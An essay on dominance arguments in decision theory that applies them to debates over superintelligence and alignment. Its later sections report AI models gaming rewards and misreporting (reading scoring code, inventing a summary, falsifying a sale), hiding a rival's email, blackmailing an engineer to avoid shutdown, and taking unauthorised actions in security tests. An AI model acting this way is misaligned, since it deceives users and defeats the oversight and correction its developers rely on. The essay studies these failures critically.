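# Dominance arguments about advanced AI and the cases they leave out

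## What a dominance argument is and when it is valid

A dominance argument is an argument that someone should choose an act because it is at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case. The person choosing doesn't need to know which case is the real one or how likely each case is. Suppose a railway sells a ticket for the six o'clock train and, at the same price, an open ticket for any train that evening. A traveller can buy the open ticket without working out whether she will be late, because it is just as good if she is on time and better if she is late.

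The mathematician Blaise Pascal used dominance reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue for belief in God, and in 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage placed it near the foundations of modern decision theory. People on every side of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) use it. Some have argued that superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) will be harmless however it turns out, others that a country should race to build it whatever its rivals do, and others that precautions are worth taking whether or not the danger is real. Dominance arguments are appealing because experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and such an argument appears to make their disagreement irrelevant. Whether it does depends mostly on which cases it lists.

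### Acts, states and results

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, one of the choices open to the person deciding. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that bears on the result. Each cell holds the result of that act in that state, usually as a number for how much the person values it. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* has the example of someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella:

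| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

Getting wet has a value of −10 for her, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a value of −1. Neither act is better in both columns, so she has to consider probabilities. The usual measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If she puts the chance of rain at 30%, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.7 = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected value of −10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = −3. She should take the umbrella, even though she thinks the day will probably be dry.

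If the umbrella doubles as a sunshade and she would be glad of it in the sun, the −1 becomes, say, +1. Taking it is then better in both rain and dry weather, so it strictly dominates leaving it. If instead the umbrella is so light that she never notices it, the −1 becomes 0. Taking it is then better in the rain and equally good in the dry, so it weakly dominates leaving it, which means that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In both cases she can decide without knowing the chance of rain.

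The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a still stronger relation, called superdominance. One act superdominates another when its worst result is at least as good as the other's best, and in some state it does strictly better. Its example is a magician's coin that might be fair, biased or two-headed. A free bet on heads pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while a free bet on tails pays nothing or $1. Betting on heads superdominates betting on tails because its lowest payoff equals the highest payoff from tails, and it pays more if the coin lands heads.

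Savage illustrated what he called the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy now, without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other extralogical principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance", though he conceded that people can seldom settle a decision by it (Pearl, 2016, *The Sure-Thing Principle*).

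Savage left the principle informal. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (the same title as Pearl's paper), separate two ideas that it covers. One is ordinary dominance, where knowing the state settles what each act will bring. The other applies when knowing the state settles only part of the uncertainty, and it implies that if two acts have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais challenged this second idea with a lottery of 100 tickets. Gamble A pays $1 million on every ticket. Gamble B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Many people prefer A. But when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing in either gamble, many of the same people prefer B, even though both gambles changed in the same way. Allais thought both preferences reasonable. His challenge does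 not affect ordinary dominance, because neither gamble dominates the other when A pays more on ticket 1 and B pays more on tickets 2 to 11.

Dominance is therefore about as secure as principles of choice get, although problems arise in applying it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* even takes it as the most basic rule of rational preference and builds a theory of expected value on it.

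### Why it works, and what it needs

The proof takes a few lines. Let the states have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, which add up to 1. Let act A bring results worth a₁, a₂, … aₙ in those states, and act B results worth b₁, b₂, … bₙ. Subtracting one expected value from the other gives

EV(A) − EV(B) = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + pₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

If A strictly dominates B, every bracket is positive. Probabilities are never negative, and at least one is above zero, so the sum is positive and A has the higher expected value whatever the probabilities are. If A only weakly dominates B, the sum cannot be negative, and it is positive if some state in which A does better has a probability above zero.

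That subtraction relies on two assumptions. The first is that the listed states are exhaustive, meaning that they leave no possibility out, and do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to 1. Pearl cites a proof that the sure-thing principle holds only for cases that divide up the possibilities without overlap. The second assumption is independence, meaning that the choice of act does not change how likely each state is, so the same p₁ multiplies both a₁ and b₁.

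Savage's businessman shows how easy the first assumption is to overlook. He considered only two candidates. Baccelli and Hartmann, for a different, technical purpose, add an Independent to the race. Suppose the Independent has promised to run a motorway through the property. The businessman's conclusions about the Democrat and the Republican are still true, but it no longer follows that he should buy. The sum now has a third term, which is large and negative and is weighted by the Independent's chance of winning.

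The standard warning about independence is a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. In the version told by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is also wasted effort, so he had better not study. *Decision Theory* puts numbers on it:

| | Pass | Fail |
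|---|---|---|
| Study | 18 | −5 |
| Do not study | 20 | −3 |

Not studying is better by 2 in each column, and the columns cover every possibility. The argument still fails, because studying makes passing more likely. Let the student's chance of passing be p if he studies and r if he does not. Studying is then worth 18p − 5(1 − p), or 23p − 5, and not studying is worth 23r − 3. Studying is therefore better if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about nine percentage points.

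The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised the same problem for Savage's businessman. Suppose the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help the Democrat win. Suppose also, as Pearl fills in the story, that the businessman thinks this Democrat would be a disaster for the city. The purchase is a good deal after the election whoever has won, but may be a terrible one before it. In Jeffrey's better-known case, a nation seems bound to do better by disarming, whether there is war or peace. The same problem arises there for anyone who believes that weapons deter war. A version also occurs in medicine when doctors get better at detecting an illness, and some people move from the group labelled healthy to the group labelled ill. These people were the sickest of the healthy and are healthier than most of the ill, so average survival rises in both groups, even though only the sizes of the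 groups have changed and nobody lives longer.

Philosophers disagree about what independence should mean. Jeffrey wanted the states to be statistically independent of the acts. Pearl considers that stricter than necessary and asks only that the act not cause the states to become more or less likely. The two readings can give different answers when an act is evidence of a state but doesn't cause it. In an example from *Decision Theory*, a man at a bar reasons that people who order a third cocktail tend to have addictive personalities, and that people with addictive personalities tend to become smokers. If his personality is already fixed, refusing the drink won't make him less likely to smoke, so on the causal reading he may as well have it. Jeffrey's theory can still count against ordering the drink, because ordering it is evidence that he will become a smoker. When an act does change the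 probabilities of the states, as studying does, both sides agree that the dominance argument fails.

Superdominance is an exception because it holds even when the choice affects the probabilities of the outcomes. A superdominates B if A's worst result is at least as good as B's best. Any weighted average of A's results is then at least as high as any weighted average of B's, even if the weights differ. If betting on heads superdominates betting on tails, heads is still the side to choose even when the magician can switch coins after hearing the bet.

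A table can also leave out an option, which is a missing row, or a consequence, which makes the values in its cells wrong. In the example of the umbrella that doubles as a sunshade, taking it beat leaving it in both rain and sun. If a neighbour now offers the walker a door-to-door lift, which she values at 5 in any weather, taking the umbrella still beats leaving it, but she should accept the lift. A missing option can therefore make the recommendation wrong even when the comparison is right. A missing consequence can change the comparison itself. If the walker tends to lose umbrellas on buses and should have entered a cost of 2 for that risk in both columns, taking the umbrella is worth −2 in rain and −1 in sun, against −10 and 0 for leaving it, so it no longer dominates. Strict dominance survives a forgotten cost that is smaller than the margin in every column. Weak dominance fails if the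 dominant act has any forgotten cost, however small, in a column where the two acts tie.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The most famous dominance argument has both a missing consequence and a missing state. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and that we must nevertheless bet one way or the other by how we live. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out this first stage of his reasoning as follows:

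| | God exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Bet that he exists | Gain all | Status quo |
| Bet that he does not | Misery | Status quo |

Betting that God exists superdominates betting that he does not, because the worst outcome of the first bet is the status quo, which is also the best outcome of the second. Even if we accept these outcomes, the argument needs one small assumption, that the probability of God's existence is above zero. A strict atheist who sets it at exactly zero gives no weight to the only case in which the bets differ, and so has no reason to prefer either.

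Pascal himself raised the missing consequence through an imaginary opponent, who replies, "Yes, I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires sacrifices, and if God does not exist, the believer has made them for nothing. The two cells on the right are then no longer tied. Wagering against God has the better outcome there, so wagering for God no longer dominates. Pascal answered with a different kind of argument, which uses probabilities and an infinite reward. If God exists with any positive probability p and the reward is infinite, then wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × p plus something finite, which is infinite. Wagering against God has, by his account, only a finite expected value, so wagering for God is better however large the finite sacrifice. This argument from expected value is what philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager".

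The missing state troubles both versions. Pascal's table has a column for the God he believed in and a column for no God. Other gods are conceivable, and some of them might reward and punish quite differently. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces this "many gods" objection back to Diderot. Add a single rival, who rewards only people who did not wager for Pascal's God, and the table becomes:

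| | Pascal's God exists | No god exists | The rival god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for Pascal's God | Gain all | Status quo | Misery |
| Do not | Misery | Status quo | Gain all |

No row dominates any longer. The infinite reward cannot save the argument either, because a bet on the rival also has infinite expected value as long as there is some positive probability that he exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* remark that any other source of infinite reward can serve as the rival, including a "supreme pleasure machine" whose rewards don't depend on what anyone believes. They also mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him.

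How much the objection proves is debatable. The philosopher Craig Duncan thinks that the ambitious version most critics use fails, but that a more modest version still defeats the standard wager.

Pascal's argument divides the possibilities into two cases, or branches, which together cover everything, since either his God exists or he does not. Any pair of branches of the form "X or not X" does the same. But "not X" includes many different worlds, and Pascal gave them all the same outcome, "status quo", which is wrong for a world with the rival god in it. Checking a dominance argument therefore means confirming both that its branches cover every possibility and that the outcome given for each branch is right for every world in that branch.

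### Dilemmas, sound and unsound

Many arguments with this structure are stated without mentioning acts or probabilities. They take the form that logicians call a constructive dilemma: either A or B; if A, then C; if B, then C; therefore C. The form is valid, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, whether or not A and B exclude each other. In the complex version, each alternative has its own consequence: either A or B; if A, then Q; if B, then R; therefore Q or R. A destructive dilemma is an argument against a claim whose consequences cannot all come about: if E, then G and H; either not G or not H; therefore not E.

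A false dilemma, in the widest sense, presents too few alternatives, or too few of their consequences, as if the list were complete. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, stresses that such an argument can be logically valid and still be bad. Building on her earlier work, she recognises four types: the false quandary, the defeasible sound quandary, the false obstruction and the defeasible sound obstruction. Quandaries have the form of a constructive dilemma, and obstructions have the form of a destructive dilemma. "False" means the statement of the alternatives is untrue or incomplete. "Defeasible sound" means the premises are true as far as they go, but further information can still overturn what people took the argument to show.

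Her example of a false quandary concerns a boss who treats a colleague unfairly. Either you talk to him about it or you avoid the discussion. If you talk to him, he will carry on because you dared to criticise him. If you avoid it, he will carry on because nobody has challenged him. So he will carry on either way. You can escape the quandary by asking the human resources department to speak to him, an option the argument omits.

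An obstruction is an argument against doing something. Suppose a town could build a bridge only by raising taxes and closing its ferry, and the council will not do both. Then the town will not build the bridge. If the council would do both, the argument has a false premise. If the council would refuse, the argument is sound, but it may still mislead because it omits that the bridge would put a hospital within ten minutes' reach. A council that knew about the hospital might reconsider what it is willing to do.

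The defeasible sound types deserve more attention than they get, since the usual advice for spotting a false dilemma (look for the third option) does not help with them. Suppose someone with a bad knee must either have an operation or go without it. If she has it, she will spend the summer on crutches; if she does not, she will spend the summer limping. So she faces either crutches or a limp. There is no third option, and each step is true, but the argument leaves out what happens after the summer. With the operation her knee will be sound by autumn, and without it the knee will keep getting worse. Tomić calls the proper reply "active criticism", in which the critic accepts the alternatives and the stated consequences, and adds the consequences the argument omitted. In the complex form, Q or R becomes Q or R together with Z or W, and the choice may well depend on Z and W. In a decision table,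 active criticism fills in a missing consequence, whereas the reply to the argument about the boss adds a row.

A dominance argument is a dilemma that ends in a recommendation. Either state 1 or state 2 holds. If state 1 holds, A is better, and if state 2 holds, A is also better, so A is better and you should do it. The example of the student who would not study shows that the last step also requires that doing A not change the odds of the two states, which the logic of dilemmas does not guarantee.

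### How likely a missing case has to be

Finding a missing state shows that an argument is not a dominance argument. The act it recommends might still be the better bet, if the missing state is improbable enough or would do little enough harm.

Suppose that act A beats act B by an amount g in every state on the list, and loses to it by an amount L in one state that the list omits. Let q be the probability of the omitted state, the same whichever act the person chooses. The listed states then have a total probability of 1 − q, and

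EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − q)g − qL.

This is positive when g is greater than q(g + L), so A remains better only if

q < g / (g + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability, at which the expected loss from the omitted case equals the expected gain from all the others. It depends only on the ratio of g to L, so the units can be money, lives or anything else the person is willing to measure on one scale. With g = 1 and L = 99, the break-even probability is 1/100, or 1%. An act that is slightly better in every case considered is then the wrong choice if the omitted case has a probability above 1%.

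| Loss in the omitted state, for a gain of 1 in every listed state | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

The umbrella table works the same way. Somebody who forgot about rain would see only the dry column, where leaving the umbrella at home is better by 1. In the omitted rain column, it is worse by 10. Leaving it is therefore right only when the chance of rain is below 1/11, or about 9%.

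If the margin varies across the listed states, g is its average, weighted by how likely those states are. If there are several omitted states, each needs its own term in the sum, and some of those states may favour A. The rule is not useful when the stakes are infinite. As L grows without limit, the break-even probability approaches zero, so a rival god matters however improbable it is, and if the rewards are infinite on both sides, the subtraction has no definite answer. When the stakes are finite, the rule makes the vague complaint "you have forgotten something" specific enough to debate, because people can argue about how bad the omitted case would be and how likely it is.

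The rule also covers the student, because in a case like his a failure of independence can be redescribed as a missing state. His argument works only if "pass" means that he will pass whether or not he studies, and "fail" means that he will fail whether or not he studies. On that reading, his two columns omit the state in which he passes only if he studies. In that state, not studying brings −3 and studying brings 18, so not studying loses him 21. In each of the other two states, it gains him 2. The break-even probability of the omitted state is therefore 2/(2 + 21), or 2/23, the same nine percentage points as before.

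## The argument that an AI is either too stupid to be dangerous or too clever to misunderstand us

Many warnings about superintelligence resemble the story of King Midas, whose wish came true too literally. In one, engineers ask an AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, they ask for paper clips, and it turns the reachable universe, including people, into paper clips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that they require an AI clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc ...". Pinker considers working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so he doesn't believe a machine that brilliant could misunderstand its instructions so badly.

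Pinker accuses his opponents of a contradiction. His point also supports a dominance argument, reconstructed here because he doesn't set it out in this form. The choice is whether to build a very capable AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The argument is that an AI that doesn't understand what we mean is too stupid to do much harm, and one that does understand will do what we meant. Special work on alignment is wasted in both cases, so we may as well skip it.

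These two branches are exhaustive, but the outcome given for each is doubtful, and Pinker himself supplies reasons to doubt both. He describes intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, so a computer may simulate the climate without being able to charm anybody. A machine could likewise be superb at chemistry, or at breaking into other computers, and still be poor at reading intentions, in which case the first branch would not be harmless. Against the idea that clever robots would want to conquer us, Pinker also insists that being smart is different from wanting something. If so, a machine could understand what we meant without wanting to do it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed this tension in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He asked why, if intelligence is separate from motivation, a great deal of it couldn't serve goals that look insane to us. People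 have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends.

Separating what an AI understands from what it aims at gives four cases:

| | Aims at what people meant | Aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
| Understands what people meant | Does what they meant | Knows they would object, and carries on |
| Misunderstands | Tries to help, and blunders | Carries on without knowing they would object |

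The reconstructed argument treats the whole top row as if it were the top left cell. It also assumes that everything in the bottom row is harmless.

### Would people hand over control without testing?

Pinker also argues that the scenarios require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. He thinks this is equally absurd, because engineers develop technology in increments, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He points out that during the twentieth century, rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their highs.

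This is a forecast about how people will behave, and the record he cites is evidence for it. But he credits that record to governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics, which is possible only when people survive the accidents. The record also depends on people taking the hazards seriously. Engineers who were persuaded that a clever machine could not misunderstand them would have less reason to test it, so the forecast is least reliable among people who accept the conclusion it is supposed to support.

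Aaronson adds that people did build nuclear weapons, for what seemed excellent reasons at the time. He expects dangerous AI to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it would be code that anyone could copy, and one such system would be enough.

Replying to another critic, Pinker complained that people who worry about AI imagine a machine without obvious safeguards and then say it needs them. He wrote that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paper clips, when even his food processor has a safety guard. Pinker and the researchers he criticises disagree about whether ordinary engineering will supply safeguards, though they seem to agree that safeguards are necessary.

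### Loosemore's charge of inconsistency

The objection is older than Pinker's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had imagined an AI that learned to value smiling faces and filled the galaxy with microscopic ones. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that this AI was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) developed Hibbard's reply into a theory of what such an AI would have to be like.

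Suppose that an AI plans to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting in jars, and its programmers protest. Loosemore argued that a capable AI would know that its abstract concepts are only loosely connected to the world, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources. If it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its own conclusion as beyond error, which Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would contain a contradiction. He expected the system to notice this and redesign itself to weigh many soft constraints at once, as human brains do. He counted about seven billion minds that worked this way, and no human-level mind built on rigid logic with an explicit goal.

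Loosemore's view is often summarized as the claim that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. In an online exchange, he said that he had never made that argument and that his own was very different. He objects to people who predict that an AI will be wildly incoherent on one subject and flawless on all the others, including how to stop anyone from switching it off. He argued that they have to explain why the incoherence would be confined to one subject. This is a better argument than the one he disowned because it assumes only that such lopsided competence is unlikely, not that a machine which misunderstands us is harmless.

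The argument still depends on the AI having made a mistake by its own standards. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, explains that in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI believes its programmers' protest and understands that they now regard the goal they gave it as an error. This doesn't change what it does, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want. Similarly, a chemist at a tobacco company can accept every finding about lung cancer and go on making cigarettes more addictive without contradicting himself, though his critics may call him wicked.

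Loosemore answered that an AI whose goal includes checking its plans with its programmers would not rewire their brains before asking them, because it would want to check as much as it wanted anything else. He is right if the check is a condition on acting. Yudkowsky had considered a different instruction, to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring their brains might satisfy very well, so how the check is written matters a great deal. Another participant in the exchange replied that the difficulty was getting the right goal into the AI to begin with. Loosemore accepted that an AI which only appeared to have that goal was a different case, and left it for another day. His argument holds for the AI he specified but does not cover an AI with some other goal.

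### Bensinger's missing case

The writer Rob Bensinger focused on that other case in a 2013 essay about Loosemore's earlier writing. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values, which leads to catastrophe, and then looks for an explanation. If the AI was too stupid to understand him or too weak to do as he asked, it was not a superintelligence. If it hated him, somebody must have made it hateful on purpose, because a mind that nobody had aimed at people would more likely be indifferent to them. By this reasoning, no explanation is left, so the catastrophe must have been impossible, and anyone can make an AI safe by telling it to be friendly.

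Bensinger then asks whether the reader has spotted the missing option, which is that the AI did not care what he meant, and was not stupid, weak or hostile. Indifference appears in the argument as the reason for ruling out hatred, but not in the list of options.

A system "cares" about what people meant, with or without feelings, if it would act differently had they meant something else. Its understanding is how accurately it represents the world. A superintelligence would understand our wishes, probably in more detail than we could describe them, but that doesn't settle what it would do with the information. Some people believe that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also discover true morality and follow it, but that is a separate argument with its own premises.

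Bensinger argues against relying on an instruction such as "once you are clever enough to know what friendliness is, become friendly". The program that people write at the start, which he calls the seed, is not yet a superintelligence and has no deep understanding of the word "friendliness". Its programmers, who don't fully understand friendliness either, therefore have to give it a test for recognising it. If the test is slightly wrong, the system will aim at the wrong target as it grows. Later it will be able to see the mistake, and even to predict how horrified its makers would be, but it will have no motive to correct it.

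He also gives reasons to expect the dangerous skill to come first. Many more people work on making AI capable than on making it friendly. Writing software that writes better software is also a different ability from understanding human values, and a seed can start improving itself with only the programming ability. Finally, intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so a system with a slightly faulty design would still have reason to become more intelligent. It would have less reason to develop concern for people, which is useful for very few goals.

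The option this argument leaves out is an AI that understands what we mean but doesn't care. The mere possibility of such an AI is enough to refute the claim that a clever AI must be safe. The essay's further claim, that a clever AI will probably be like this, relies on a particular picture of how AI develops, in which people write a goal into a primitive system that then improves itself beyond their control.

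### Is weighing goals part of intelligence?

Pinker has a reply that accepts the difference between knowing and wanting. He thinks an AI with only one goal is not really intelligent, because real tasks involve conflicting goals. The ability to choose the action that best satisfies all of them "is intelligence", he writes, so engineers could not build an intelligent system and forget to include it. On this view, an AI that flooded a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level would be bad at its job.

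This is right about the skill of weighing goals, but it doesn't settle which goals an AI has or how much each one counts. Suppose that a programming assistant gives a plan 10 points multiplied by the plan's chance of passing the user's tests, and adds w points if the plan is what the user really wanted. An honest program has a 60% chance of passing and scores 6 + w. A cheat that is certain to pass scores 10. The assistant will be honest only if w is more than 4. Making it more intelligent will improve its estimate of the honest program's chance of passing and its understanding of what the user wanted, but it won't change w. If w is 1, an assistant that weighs its goals perfectly will knowingly cheat.

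More intelligence could still help if it made the assistant so good at programming that honest work was certain to pass. The honest program would then score 10 + w, and any positive w would be enough. But greater ability also brings new tasks that are too hard to do honestly, and new ways to cheat.

A stronger form of the counter-reply starts from how companies now build AI. Bensinger pictured programmers who have to define friendliness in code before the system understands anything. A modern language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which teaches it a good deal about what people mean and what they think is right. Developers shape its behaviour afterwards. They can write principles in ordinary English and have a model judge and rewrite answers according to them, so nobody has to turn "friendliness" into mathematics. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing,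 because there is now a long period in which a model understands a lot and people can still retrain it. A model can still know what people want without caring about it, so the training has to make that understanding govern what the model does. Researchers can test whether it does.

### What current models do

Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a model gets a high score in a way that the person who set the task did not want. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a study of it in June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, that dealt mainly with OpenAI's model o3. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in which the model could read the code that would score it, o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. On a larger set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or under 1%. In one run, o3 was supposed to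 write a fast routine for a calculation, but it wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already worked out.

METR also asked o3 whether a solution of this kind matched the user's intent, and it answered no ten times out of ten. A model that could not tell what users wanted would not have answered so consistently, so a simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation of the cheating. But METR asked afterwards, and a model, like a person, may recognise a cheat when asked about it without having considered the matter while working.

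In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report the year's broadest comparable measurement. They note that METR released only three of its tasks. They built eight settings and published all of them. In one, the model has to complete a batch of tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty, and the model knows that the automatic check is loose. The honest course is to leave that answer out or report the problem. In another, the model acts as a salesperson who can reach a quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, it sorts a user's email, which includes a message recommending a rival email assistant. The measure is how much more often the model hides this message than one recommending a replacement for a different product.

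Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at one point found the empty file, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

The study's most relevant comparison here is between models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In each of four pairs of openly available models, the one with more of this training gamed the task more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with it. If gaming came from failing to understand the task, training that makes models more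 capable should have reduced it. Part of the increase may be due to ability alone, since some of the weaker models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested at different levels of reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning at all.

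Not every case these researchers counted is clear evidence of indifference. In one setting, the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, which it could reasonably take as a statement of what the user wants. In the coding settings, one of the tests is wrong, and a model might think its job is to pass the tests it has. The results from changed instructions are better evidence, because a model that has been clearly forbidden to cheat does not have to guess what its user wants. When the researchers explicitly told models not to exploit the flaw, or gave them a way to withdraw from the task, gaming fell substantially but did not stop.

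Something similar has happened outside such experiments. In 2026, Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic traced these incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

These findings provide real examples of the case that the dilemma leaves out, which is enough to refute the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The harm in the experiments was a false sales record or a fake summary. The designers also chose tasks with a loophole, so the 30% rate does not estimate how often models cheat in general, let alone the chance that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us.

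The size of that chance matters. Suppose that skipping alignment work gains 1 unit if all goes well and loses 999 if the AI turns out to be capable and indifferent. Skipping it is then worthwhile only if the probability of such an AI is below 0.1%. Pinker could accept that such an AI is possible and argue that the probability is below 0.1%, but he would need evidence for that, whereas the dilemma seemed to make any estimate unnecessary.

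### Can training make a model act on what it understands?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that models from several companies would sometimes do something seriously wrong in fictional ethical dilemmas. For instance, a model playing an email assistant might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reproduces some of the models' reasoning. One model recognised that using an affair as leverage could count as blackmail but gave this too little weight, calling it an ethical grey area and deciding that its goal was more important.

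They then tried to train the behaviour away. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Rate of misaligned action |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics and values | About 3% |
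| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% or less |

The last row is surprising because the user had the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only gave advice, yet the training changed what the AI did when it had to act for itself. It also needed about 28 times less text than the training in the row above. The quality of the explanations seems to explain these results. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why), the rate went back up to 19%.

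In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which targeted the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

So developers can use a model's understanding to change its conduct, as the counter-reply predicted, but the attempt can also fail. In the same work, training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in a separate, broader set of audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character it can describe.

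Kutasov and colleagues think that in the original blackmail scenario the model often treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. On this account, the blackmail came less from a settled indifference to people than from the character the model thought it was playing. That gives some hope for training, but good conduct in one role may not carry over to another.

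A later Anthropic paper, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), describes an experiment in which Claude, without human direction, trained other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violations of privacy. Claude found a fix for all ten that did not make the models less capable. This is encouraging about how easily developers can apply such methods. But the models improved on the tests Claude was working on, and in the earlier study, good scores on a target test were misleading.

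In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Anthropic, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of a single experiment, but it comes from someone at the company that produced the most promising results. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so asking a model whether it knew that it was cheating, as METR did, may become less informative.

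Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards when training encourages it, and they describe aligning superintelligent models as an unsolved problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), their colleague Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about later ones.

One reason for such worry is that, as *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the task, an AI's motives have to prevent it from going rogue even when going rogue would succeed. The paper starts with the easier job of getting an AI to follow instructions when it has no such opportunity. The experiments with blackmail and faked summaries all belong to this easier stage, because the models in them had no chance of escaping human control. Developers cannot safely run the same kind of experiment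 on a system that could escape, so they will have to infer how it would behave from how it behaved when it could not.

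## The argument that if nothing matters, nothing is lost by building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted people to build superintelligence as fast as possible. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which he wrote after changing his mind, reconstructs the argument that had persuaded him in 1997. He didn't know whether life has any meaning, but he reasoned that if it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, and that possibility cancels out of any calculation of expected value. He could therefore act as if life had a meaning, even without knowing what it was. Since people were still arguing about what it was, he thought the question was probably too hard for them and they needed a superintelligence to answer it.

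He also had a reply for anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that such a critic must think either that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, which he himself saw no reason to believe, or that there was no right thing to do, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong.

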